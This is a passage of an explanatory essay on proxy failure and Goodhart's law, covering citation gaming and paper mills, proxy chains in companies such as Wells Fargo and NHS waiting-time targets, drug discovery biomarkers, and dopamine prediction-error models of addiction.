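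*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines how these businesses survive. One broker in India advertised publication in a list of journals. As databases removed some of them for poor standards, the broker offered others. According to The New York Times (2025), Richardson and colleagues calculated that the number of suspicious new papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15. At those rates, suspicious papers would multiply 16-fold in six years and all papers would increase by about a third. Some of the measured growth may reflect better detection.

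AI has made paper mills' work easier. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, by a journal's editor-in-chief, reports that mills once employed people with PhDs to prepare papers but now also use AI, which can produce realistic data from open datasets. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used one public American health survey to link a single factor to a health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first ten months of 2024.

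Tools that produce a passable paper from public data narrow the gap in effort between weak and strong researchers, which makes a publication list a less reliable signal. An AI-written paper can still report sound research, and the count alone doesn't prove that AI wrote the papers.

### Treadmill or growth?

*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) provides the broadest evidence of metric inflation, based on an analysis of more than 120 million papers. Researchers who started their careers in 2000 published an average of 4.05 papers in their first ten years, compared with 1.55 for those who started in 1950. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014, while author and reference lists grew. By 2016, 51.3% of journal papers appeared in journals ranked in the top quarter of at least one subject, which looks much like grade inflation.

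Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law is at work, but their data can't separate it from other causes. Author lists have been growing since 1900, long before the h-index existed. Fire and Guestrin also count a self-citation whenever a paper cites another that shares any of its authors, so self-citation rises automatically as author lists grow. Unlike Butler, they have no comparison group that was free of the incentive.

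The sequence from publication counts to altmetrics as a whole is not a treadmill either. Garfield and Hirsch wanted more informative measures and were not mainly responding to cheating. New measures were mostly added to the older ones, which stayed in use. Fashion and better databases could explain much of the sequence.

The clearest treadmills are smaller cases in which new exploitation followed a correction. When the database company began checking for journals that cited themselves, some journals turned to trading citations. When databases removed weak journals in which brokers had placed papers, at least one broker moved to others. The Australian and Italian cases show researchers responding to a rule, but they don't show new exploitation after a correction. In Norway, the more careful rule seems to have held.

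Mario Biagioli and Alexandra Lippman, editors of the 2020 collection *Gaming the Metrics*, see a broader shift from "publish or perish" to "impact or perish". Misconduct once mostly meant fabricating or copying research. Now it also includes fake peer reviews and citation rings, which can promote a paper whose findings are genuine. This change fits the pattern of a proxy treadmill, although the growth of paper mills shows that the older kind of fraud persists.

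### Bad measures without a feedback loop

Kapeller and colleagues argue that many bad proxies were bad from the start. They accept citation gaming as a true case of proxy failure, but they also discuss scientific publishers, whose profit margins of 20 to 40% are weak evidence of how well they serve science. Publishers receive manuscripts and peer review for free, so their high profits would be misleading even if nobody gamed them. Public influence is another example. Eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s and would have scored highly on a measure of public attention.

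John and colleagues concede the point in their reply. They distinguish *open* failure, in which a proxy is simply poor, from *closed* failure, in which it gets worse because people optimise it. Their original theory covered only closed failure. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. Altmetrics may be an open failure. The h-index in physics could be either, since nobody has established why author lists grew.

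*Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a measure can lose accuracy as people make it more *legible*, or easier to observe and act on. Psychologists are supposed to check a test against several kinds of evidence, including a theory of what it measures, but they often keep the statistical checks and drop the harder theoretical questions. Higgins and colleagues call this "proxy pruning". For example, some researchers prefer wellbeing measures that correlate strongly with income and freedom, without first deciding whether wellbeing means happiness, life satisfaction or something else.

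John and colleagues first classify this as an open failure, because psychologists don't make the tests worse by trying to understand the mind. They then say it becomes a closed failure if the goal is to communicate valid findings, because competition for journal space favours simple scores. That is reasonable, but it means the same practice can be either kind of failure, depending on the goal one chooses.

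Milind Watve, an independent researcher in India, thinks John and colleagues underestimate how far proxy failure has gone in academia. Watve uses "proxy complementarity" for cases where a proxy persists because several groups benefit from it at once. Authors want to publish in journals with high impact factors, journals want citations, and institutions avoid having to read candidates' work. In "proxy exploitation", an outside party benefits, as publishers do when they charge authors more to appear in prestigious journals. A "predatory proxy" replaces the goal altogether. In Watve's view, diabetes research counts as successful because it attracts papers, grants and awards, even though it has done little to prevent or cure the disease.

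John and colleagues accept the first two ideas but doubt that the third has fully happened, since so many researchers complain about it. This argument is weak because researchers can know that a number isn't the goal and still need it to get a job.

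## The proxy cascade: targets passed down a hierarchy

A researcher may chase citations because the department counts them. The department counts them because the university does, and the university may be trying to satisfy a funder. In such a *proxy chain*, people at each level treat the proxy set by the level above as their goal, then choose another proxy to manage the people below.

In the proxy cascade that John and colleagues describe, selection at the top of a hierarchy, for example by the market, tends to keep the lower proxies in check. This works against the build-up of errors along the chain, which might otherwise make large organisations lose sight of their purpose entirely. The name is a little confusing because "cascade" often describes a failure that spreads, as when one power cut causes others, whereas here the correction is supposed to spread downwards.

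### Profit, revenue and phone calls

In John and colleagues' example, a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department in turn judges its salespeople by how many phone calls they make.

The salespeople can make more calls by keeping each one short, even if they would sell more by staying on the line. Suppose that 20 salespeople each spend 300 minutes a day on the phone, each sale brings in $100, and the company's costs are $5,000 a day. Long calls lead to a sale one time in ten and short calls one time in fifty.

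| | 10-minute calls | 4-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per person per day | 30 | 75 |
| Sales per person per day | 3 | 1.5 |
| Company revenue per day | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Company profit per day | $1,000 | –$2,000 |

Calls rise by 150% while revenue halves. The head of sales, whose performance depends on revenue, now has a strong reason to stop counting calls. If the department does nothing, the company eventually goes bankrupt.

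The failure can also happen one level up, if the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick. John and colleagues argue that senior managers then have a reason to step in, because the company's survival depends on real profit.

These two failures are more dangerous together. If the department can make $3,000 of revenue look like $6,000, its head no longer has much reason to worry about short calls. Market pressure reaches the salespeople only if the measures in between are reasonably accurate.

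Revenue can also mislead when every sale is genuine. Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar, gives an example in a commentary printed with the article. A salesperson earns a commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. A salesperson who sells $1 million every quarter earns $400,000 a year, while one who closes all $4 million in one quarter earns $650,000. The company pays $250,000 more for the same sales, and its revenue becomes more erratic.

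### How much a chain loses

Even when nobody games the targets, the lowest proxy in a long chain can be a poor guide to the goal. Suppose each proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the level above, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. If the errors at each link are independent, the correlations multiply, so after three links the lowest proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

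Now suppose the company promotes the people who score in the top 1% on the lowest proxy. If scores follow a bell curve, they average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on that proxy. Multiplying this by the proxy's correlation with the goal gives their expected average on the goal, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one in seven of them would be in the top 1% on the goal.

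| Links between goal and proxy | Correlation with the goal | Average position of the selected 1% on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law applied several times. The calculation assumes that the goal and all the proxies are jointly Gaussian, so each follows a bell curve and the relationships between them stay linear even at the extremes. If those relationships weaken or reverse at very high scores, the selected people will do worse than the table indicates.

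The assumption of independent errors matters too. With two links of 0.8, the correlation between the top and the bottom could be anything from 0.28, if the errors compound, to 1, if they cancel out. A longer chain is therefore not always worse. Customer satisfaction, for example, might predict a company's long-term value better than this year's revenue does, even if managers introduced it as a way to raise revenue.

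Incentives usually make the results worse than these figures, because the correlation of 0.8 describes behavior before anyone rewarded the proxy. If a bonus for calls reduces the last of the three correlations to 0.4, the correlation for the whole chain falls to 0.26, and the selected 1% are only 0.7 standard deviations above average on the goal.

A correlation also doesn't show whether everyone's performance has fallen. If all 20 salespeople switch to short calls, the ones who make the most calls may still sell the most. The correlation would then stay as high as before, even if revenue halved.

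### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, pushed its branch staff to sell more products to existing customers, a practice called cross-selling. A customer who chooses to hold several accounts is probably worth more to a bank, so the number of accounts is a plausible proxy for future profit. But KQED's *Investigation of Wells Fargo Sales Practices Details 'Dramatic Failure'* reports that, to meet aggressive sales goals, employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

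The people at the top of the hierarchy reacted late. Wells Fargo's independent directors began their investigation in September 2016, the same month the bank was fined $185 million. They published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after their lawyers had done 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

The directors found that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, disliked hearing bad news and tried to stop investigations from reaching more senior people. Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* says she also withheld from the board the number of employees the bank had dismissed. The directors criticised the chief executive, John Stumpf, for being "too slow to investigate". 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017) reports that the bank decided to take back more than $75 million in pay from the two executives.

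The board blamed two people who had already left and may have been protecting itself, so its account of who knew what needs some caution. The basic sequence of events is clear, though, and doesn't fit the cascade very well. Wells Fargo was subject to market selection, but a fine from regulators set off the crisis, not bankruptcy or a collapse in profits. Any correction from the board also had to pass through managers who controlled what the board heard. Firing employees who broke the rules did not help much, because their replacements faced the same sales goals.

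### Waiting times in English hospitals

Hospitals in England's public health service, the NHS, don't normally go bankrupt if they treat patients slowly. In the early 2000s the government tried to put pressure on them by setting targets, publishing their performance and threatening the jobs of managers who failed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this system as targets combined with "an element of terror".

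Waiting times fell sharply. According to the National Audit Office, the share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Gwyn Bevan of the London School of Economics (LSE) compared England with the rest of the United Kingdom. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* explains that the four national health services were very similar except in how they were governed. This similarity makes it easier to separate the effect of England's targets from other changes. LSE also quotes Nicholas Timmins, who has written about the four services, as having "no doubt" that the approach worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

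But short waits are only part of good care. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, published in the BMJ in 2006, points out that when hospitals report that they have met a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened:

- Care is as good as the government intended, including the parts that nobody measures.
- The measured services have improved at the expense of others.
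- Hospitals have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
- Hospitals have missed the target and concealed it.

Bevan and Hood give examples of all three kinds of failure. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside emergency departments until the hospital was confident it could see them within four hours. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

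These cases are serious, but they don't show that the targets did more harm than good. Patients benefit from being treated sooner, so waiting time was a better proxy than the number of accounts at Wells Fargo. The BMJ article classes waiting time among the few good measures available. Death rates are less reliable because they can raise false alarms and miss real problems, and much of health care had no usable data on clinical quality. The government could therefore put much stronger pressure on hospitals to treat patients quickly than to treat them well.

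### Bank branches and combined scores

In 1997, Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer described a large bank that rewarded its branch managers for raising customer satisfaction. The scheme soon began to reward some of the most unprofitable branches. This could happen without anyone cheating, since extra staff and lower fees, for instance, please customers but cost the bank money. The bank might still have gained if satisfied customers stayed longer, so the result shows that raising satisfaction conflicted with current profit, but not necessarily with long-run profit.

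Many organisations respond to such conflicts by using more measures. The balanced scorecard, a popular management tool, typically covers finances, customers, internal processes, and learning or growth. Even then, the measures may not connect one level to the next. *A Deployment Process for Strategic Measurement Systems* (2013) reports two common causes. Project teams may collect data unrelated to the organisation's goals, or the organisation may have goals that no project-level measure reflects. In the second case, a team that works towards the goal gets no credit for it.

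Managers often combine several key performance indicators (KPIs) into one score. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that this hides conflicts between the indicators. If a bank adds its satisfaction and profit scores together, a change that raises satisfaction by 5 points and lowers profit by 4 looks like a small improvement. Senior managers may then trust their measurements while everyone else is frustrated with the results.

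The same paper argues that employees put most effort into whatever strongly affects a visible measure. Its framework is theoretical, so it can't show how often combined scores mislead managers. As a simple precaution, it suggests reporting the separate scores alongside the total.

### Drug discovery: a chain without gaming

A chain of proxies can mislead researchers choosing among molecules, even though molecules, unlike salespeople and hospital managers, don't know what earns a reward.

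In target-based drug discovery, researchers pick a protein that seems to be involved in a disease and look for molecules that bind to it strongly. They may then test whether a molecule changes a *biomarker*, a measurable sign of health or disease such as blood pressure. Clinical trials show only later whether patients feel better or live longer. Screening a large collection of molecules and keeping the strongest binders is the kind of selection shown in the earlier table.

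Improving a biomarker can also harm patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, two of these drugs improved this biomarker but more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients given the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

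Sadri and Paknezhad (2024), in *Reductionism and proxy failure*, argue that drug researchers have come to rely too much on binding to a target protein. Earlier researchers, such as Gertrude Elion and James Black, used knowledge of proteins to guide their search but chose molecules by their observed effects on living things. Target-based discovery has dominated for about four decades, yet only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs originated from it. Even those drugs often work partly through proteins other than the intended target.

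The 9.4% figure isn't a success rate, because it depends on how many approved drugs are older than the method and on how many projects used each approach. Showing that target-based discovery is less efficient would require comparing approved drugs per project or per dollar spent.

It is also unclear whether this is proxy failure in John and colleagues' original sense. Binding doesn't become a worse guide to a molecule's effects because researchers select for it. Researchers seem instead to have changed how heavily they rely on it. John and colleagues list the case as a closed failure, but it looks closer to an open one, where the proxy is simply poor.

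Clinical trials provide the selection at the top of this chain. They can keep a harmful or useless drug from reaching patients even if every earlier measure looked promising. But a failed trial comes after years of work, and researchers may not be able to tell from the failure alone whether they chose the wrong protein, molecule or biomarker.

### How much selection at the top can correct

John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be worse in economies without markets. They illustrate this with the story of a Soviet nail factory that made millions of flimsy nails when the authorities rewarded number, and a single enormous nail when they rewarded weight. They call the story apocryphal, so it isn't evidence for their claim. Documented cases fit the claim less neatly. English hospitals cut waiting times without the threat of bankruptcy, and a bank in a competitive market opened millions of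 unauthorised accounts.

Market selection limits proxy failure because a company can't lose money forever, but a company with low enough costs can survive a large failure. In the phone-call example, short calls turned a daily profit of $1,000 into a loss of $2,000. If the company's costs had been $2,500 a day, profit would have fallen from $3,500 to $500, and the company could have carried on indefinitely. Competitors would put it under more pressure only if they managed their own salespeople better, and no company would be at a disadvantage if the whole industry judged salespeople by their number of calls.

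This slack matters because economists have often taken the survival of a business practice as a sign that it is efficient. For example, they have explained fixed wages as an efficient way to avoid strongly rewarding an imperfect measure. But a practice may also survive because it isn't harmful enough to put a company out of business. John and colleagues add that markets may not yet have had time to respond to new forms of gaming.

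Bankruptcy also doesn't fix bad proxies. In a commentary on the article, Jonathan Bartlett objects that selection can remove bad proxies or favour good ones that already exist, but can't create good ones or fix bad ones. John and colleagues reply that selection is still a hard constraint on what survives. Both points seem right. Fear of bankruptcy can make managers look for the problem, but they still have to find it and think of a better measure. If they fail, the company's good departments close along with the bad one.

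The cascade also protects only the goal at the top. If unauthorised accounts had brought Wells Fargo large fees without attracting attention, the market would have rewarded the bank for opening them. Profit is a proxy for what a company contributes to society, and it is a poor one when the company harms other people without paying for it, as with pollution. A tax on carbon emissions can bring profit closer to the social goal by making the polluter pay. Without such a correction, a company that eliminates every internal proxy failure may only become better at profiting from pollution.

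The claim that excessive proxy failure leads to bankruptcy is hard to disprove, because "excessive" could just mean bad enough to cause bankruptcy. Comparing industries would be a more useful test. If market selection keeps internal proxies aligned with profit, companies in highly competitive industries should drop a KPI sooner after it stops predicting profit than companies in industries with little competition.

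### Ornaments and extinction

John and colleagues suggest that natural selection can constrain mate choice in a similar way. Females may prefer extravagant ornaments, but a male whose ornament is too cumbersome won't live long enough to breed.

That limit still allows a lot of waste. Suppose an ornament doubles a male's number of matings while he is alive but cuts his chance of surviving by 30%. A male with the ornament can expect 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many offspring as a plain male, so the ornament spreads even though it kills many of the males that carry it.

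The ornithologist Richard Prum calls the result "evolutionary decadence". One of his examples is the club-winged manakin, a South American bird whose males make sounds with modified wings. The wings may have helped each male win mates while making the species more likely to die out.

Early death and extinction constrain ornament size differently, however. If the males with the largest ornaments die young, the next generation can have smaller ones and the species continues. Extinction removes all the males, whatever the size of their ornaments. It can favour smaller ornaments only over very long periods, if species whose preferences do less harm to survival tend to outlast the others.

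A species can also survive in a precarious state for a long time. John and colleagues mention *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insects and can threaten butterfly populations by leaving them with very few males. But the study they cite, by Emily Dyson and Gregory Hurst (2004), is about how such an extreme imbalance persisted in a natural population.

Some fossil evidence suggests that selection occurs between species. In 2018 Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues studied ostracods, tiny crustaceans whose shells show how much the males invested in reproduction. They estimated that extinction rates were about ten times higher in the species with the highest male investment than in those with the lowest. This fits the idea that extinction eventually removes the most extravagant species, although it did not prevent them from evolving.

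## Addiction, sweeteners and the brain's reward signal

A chain of proxies can also form inside one person. Natural selection can favour brains that seek food, but it acts over generations, too slowly to guide the choice of a single meal. The brain has to make that choice, using signals that usually correlated with survival and reproduction in the past. Addictive drugs act directly on some of those signals.

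### From wellbeing to synapses

John and colleagues describe a hierarchy with roughly four levels:

- At the top is the goal, which can be either the organism's fitness or the person's wellbeing.
- The *valuation system*, a network that includes parts of the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, estimates how much possible actions are worth.
- *Dopamine*, a chemical messenger, strongly influences this network and helps it learn which actions paid off.
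- *Synaptic weights* are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Dopamine adjusts them, and over time they come to reflect the average value of an action.

The regulator is the circuit that ranks possible actions, which links the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. The agents are the neural representations of those actions, which compete for attention, energy and time. A drug such as cocaine raises dopamine whether or not it benefits the person. The connections behind drug-taking grow stronger, so the person becomes more likely to take the drug again. This feedback distinguishes addiction from a supernormal stimulus such as the beer bottle, since beetles didn't make bottles more common by mounting them.

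John and colleagues say their account works whether the goal is fitness or wellbeing, but these goals can conflict. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives the example of birth control, which makes people better off but reduces how many children they have. The choice of goal matters less for addiction, since a severe addiction tends to harm both fitness and wellbeing.

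### Learning from surprise

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets a surprising reward, but not when a cue has already predicted it. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues realised that this pattern matched the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what a learner got and what it expected. This quantity is used in temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists had developed for machines that learn by trial and error.

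Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains the brain's reward signal with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, you will be more willing to use the machine again, and if you get nothing, less willing. If you get the one can you expected, you learn nothing, although the drink is just as pleasant.

In symbols, the error when an animal moves from one situation to the next is

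δ = γᵈ × (*R* + *V*ₙₑₓₜ) − *V*

Here *R* is the reward on arrival, *V*ₙₑₓₜ is the value of what the animal expects the new situation to lead to, and *V* is the learned value of the situation it has just left. The factor γᵈ, with γ between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that arrives after a delay *d*. The animal then adds a fraction η of the error δ to its estimate, so the new *V* is *V* + ηδ.

Suppose a lever immediately delivers food worth 10, nothing follows the food, and η is 0.5. The lever's value to the animal starts at 0, so the first error is 10 and the value rises to 5. The second error is 5, and the value rises to 7.5. The error keeps halving, and the value approaches 10, the worth of the food.

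### A term that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen to this process if a drug produced dopamine by itself. The model adds a drug term *D* to the error and assumes that the error can never fall below *D*:

δ = max(γᵈ × (*R* + *V*ₙₑₓₜ) − *V* + *D*, *D*)

Suppose the drug also has an ordinary reward of 10, and *D* is 2.

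| Times received | Error for food | Value of food | Error for drug | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.4 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 2 | 27.5 |

From the fourth dose on, the drug's value rises by 1 every time, without limit. If there were no floor and the drug only added 2 to the error, the value would settle at 12, a fifth too high, because at that point the disappointment (10 − 12) would cancel the extra dopamine.

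The drug term can be small. In Redish's simulations it was 2.5% of the drug's ordinary reward. Simulated users became more likely to choose the drug as they gained experience, but a large enough alternative reward could still draw them away. This fits evidence that some cocaine users cut down when treatment programmes offer them vouchers for abstaining. Redish predicted that vouchers would work best early on, before the drug's value had risen far.

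Redish also thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows for ever, since the brain compensates for repeated drug use. In one version of the model, each dose reduced the effect of all rewards by 1%, so after 100 doses rewards had about 37% of their original effect. Values stayed finite in this version, and the simulated behaviour was similar.

### Testing the model

The model predicts that *blocking* should not occur with drugs. In blocking, a rat first learns that a light signals food. If the experimenter then adds a tone, the rat learns little about it, because the light already predicts the food completely and leaves no error to learn from. With a drug there should always be an error, so the rat should learn about the tone as well.

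Redish's model predicts that rats won't show blocking with cocaine, but they did in Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. A 2010 experiment by Katherine Marks and colleagues also conflicted with the model. Their rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit this prediction.

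In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues found some evidence for the model. Most of their rats showed blocking with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, although they showed normal blocking with food. Redish takes this to mean that the model describes the few animals that overvalue a drug. That is plausible, but the model would then describe what happens in vulnerable animals without explaining why they are vulnerable.

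If a drug's value keeps rising, dopamine neurons should respond more and more strongly to cues that predict the drug, but not to other cues. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. They played rats three tones, which signalled sugar water, the fast-acting opioid remifentanil, or nothing, and recorded how the same neurons responded to each. Across 21 dopamine neurons, responses to the drug tone and the sugar tone did not differ significantly, although the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar.

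However, dopamine neurons in the rats that had taken the opioid responded more strongly to the sugar tone, and even to the neutral tone, than neurons in rats that had never had it. This fits awkwardly with the theory of proxy failure, because if the dopamine signal rises by a similar amount for every option, the ranking stays the same. Something else must explain why the rats worked harder for remifentanil.

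The simple version of Redish's model, in which each dose raises the dopamine response to drug cues alone, now looks doubtful. However, twenty-one neurons are too few to rule out a small difference, and Redish built the model around cocaine, not opioids.

Drugs might also distort learning in a milder way. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that cocaine and amphetamine weakened animals' learning from losses but not from wins. Suppose an option pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 5 on average. The estimate of an animal that learns a quarter as much from each loss as from an equally large win will hover around 8. This error is limited and doesn't require a signal that learning can never cancel.

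### Tolerance, wanting and liking

Many regular drug users need increasing doses to get the same effect. When a drug floods the brain's receptors, the brain reduces its sensitivity. John and colleagues point out that other activities then lose value, so the person may neglect food, work and friends. The need for a stronger signal to get the same effect looks like escalation on a proxy treadmill. But the reduced sensitivity is a general response to overstimulation and doesn't help the brain tell useful rewards from useless ones.

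Tolerance also suggests a different model, in which animals take a drug to keep its level in the body steady. Models of this kind do well at explaining how often rats press a lever for cocaine when the experimenter changes the dose. Redish suggests that these models may describe ordinary drug use, while addiction works differently.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that it is misleading to call dopamine a pleasure chemical, as people often do. They watched rats' facial expressions for signs of pleasure or disgust while altering the animals' brain chemistry. Changes in dopamine affected how much the rats sought a reward but not how much they seemed to enjoy it. Changes in the brain's own opioids did affect enjoyment. Researchers call the two processes *wanting* and *liking*. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes wanting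 as a "magnet-like" pull that a cue can trigger.

A person can therefore want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. This makes it hard to defend addiction as the pursuit of pleasure. It also makes drug-seeking a poor guide to what the person will enjoy, let alone what is good for them.

Wanting may not be a single quantity. When each dose requires more lever presses than the last, rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between the two, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish proposes that habits control one task and deliberate planning the other, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) presents a model in which several levels of control can value a drug inconsistently.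 In that model, punishment early in drug use quickly deters the user, but after long use the lower levels have acquired a strong preference of their own. The model also allows blocking with drugs, which Redish's original model did not.

### Is dopamine a proxy for value?

John and colleagues call dopamine one of the brain's proxies for value, but that doesn't strictly follow from the prediction-error theory. In that theory, dopamine signals the difference between actual and expected reward, so a fully expected meal produces no error, however nourishing it is. If the theory is right, the learned value stored in synaptic weights is a better candidate for the proxy, and dopamine is the signal that corrects it. A drug that triggers dopamine release would then make the learned value less accurate with each use.

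The theory is also under dispute. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Three recent papers differ on how much of it needs to change:

- *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) argues that newer findings complicate the theory without overturning it. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and a single number doesn't capture all their responses.
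- *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports that dopamine is also critical for learning about events that bring no reward. A drug could then disturb what a person learns about the world in general, as well as what they value.
- *The phantastic organ* (2026) rejects the usual reading. On its view, dopamine reflects how confident the brain is in its current plan. An unexpected reward raises that confidence, so the two theories often predict the same thing, but they should come apart when useful information arrives without a reward.

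The general idea that drugs short-circuit a learning signal could still hold under any of these changes, but the exact failure would differ in each case. If dopamine represents confidence, for example, a drug makes the brain too sure of the plan to take it, even though the brain's estimate of how good the drug is might be quite accurate.

### Most users do not become addicted

In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler estimated from a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 that about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it at some point. The figure was about 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. These figures include people who tried a drug once or twice, so the risk for regular users is higher.

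A drug's effect on dopamine can't fully explain addiction, since it also occurs in users who never become dependent. John and colleagues can account for this because they claim only that there is a pressure towards failure, which self-control, law and social life may hold back. Redish's original equation is harder to reconcile with this, because it contains nothing that would let one regular user avoid addiction while another becomes addicted.

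People can become addicted to gambling without taking any drug, which is a problem for Redish's model. *Disordered gambling* notes that the model seems to make drugs uniquely addictive, and that tests of it in humans have given equivocal results. Redish has since come to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. One person may have learned too strong a habit, another may care too little about the future, and a third may be wrong about the risks. On that view, some addictions are proxy failures and others are ordinary mistakes.

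### Who decides what an addict wants?

Calling addiction a failure assumes that addicts' choices conflict with their goals. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, what people choose, from *normative preferences*, what they would want on reflection or what serves their wellbeing. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction can be rational. In their model, past use makes a drug more valuable to the user, who weighs this value against later harm and sometimes does best by continuing.

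John and colleagues reply that the theory of rational addiction rules out proxy failure by assumption, because it counts whatever an addict chooses as what the addict prefers. But according to Redish, the theory makes a different prediction from the dopamine model. It implies that drug users should respond to prices about as much as buyers of other goods do, whereas the dopamine model implies that they respond less and less as use continues. Drug use falls when prices rise, but by less than the use of natural rewards does.

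This favours Redish's model somewhat, but it doesn't show that the users are making a mistake. The fact that people persist however much they lose can't by itself distinguish an addiction from a deep commitment. People would also give up almost anything for oxygen, and the poet Osip Mandelstam kept writing after Stalin had sent him to the gulag, which admirers see as courage.

Ainslie proposes a different criterion for calling an addictive proxy a "hijacker", which is that it produces a *temporary* preference. Nothing else sets it apart, because addictions and ordinary goals use the same reward system. For example, a smoker may want to quit when thinking about next week but want a cigarette when one is at hand.

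One explanation is that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. A reward *r* after a delay *d* feels worth *r*/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and a person can choose between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10 that comes three days later. If the smaller reward is available now, it is worth 5 and the larger one is worth 10/4, or 2.5. If the smaller reward is ten days away, it is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the larger one is worth 10/14, or about 0.71. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when it becomes available. With the exponential discounting in the prediction error formula, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, so the preference would never reverse.

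Ainslie's test has the advantage that nobody else has to decide what is good for the addict. But it would exclude a heavy smoker who never wants to quit and include a dieter who regrets a single slice of cake. Preferences can also reverse in this way when the reward signal is perfectly accurate, so a temporary preference is evidence of inner conflict but not necessarily of a corrupted proxy.

In *It's the biology, stupid!*, the economist Pier Luigi Sacco (2024) objects to the idea that people maximise any single quantity, such as pleasure or utility. Sacco argues that brains practise *allostasis*, anticipating the body's needs and adjusting to keep it stable. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough, after which more water is worthless or harmful. Sacco is mainly criticising economics and agrees that drugs exploit the dopamine system, but the argument counts against John and colleagues'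 suggestion that consistent choice implies a single scale of value. So does the behaviour of the rats that worked harder for cocaine and then chose saccharin.

### Sweetness without sugar

Artificial sweeteners are John and colleagues' main example of *proxy appropriation*, in which a failure at a lower level serves a higher-level goal.

Sweet-taste receptors on the tongue respond to molecules that fit them. For most of evolutionary history, these were usually sugars, so sweetness was a good proxy for energy. Aspartame also fits the receptors, and it tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. A soft drink that would need 35 grams of sugar, or about 140 kilocalories, needs less than 0.2 grams of aspartame, which provides less than one kilocalorie.

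When a dieter uses an artificial sweetener, the sweet taste receptor fails as a guide to energy, but the dieter's deliberate goal overrides the function for which the receptor evolved. Contraception seems to be a similar case, since it separates sex from the reproduction that made sexual desire adaptive.

A dieter who saves 140 kilocalories on a drink loses the benefit by eating that much more dessert, and John and colleagues acknowledge that heavy use of sweeteners causes its own problems. The success of appropriation should be judged by the person's weight or health, not by how the drink tastes.

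### When companies exploit the reward system

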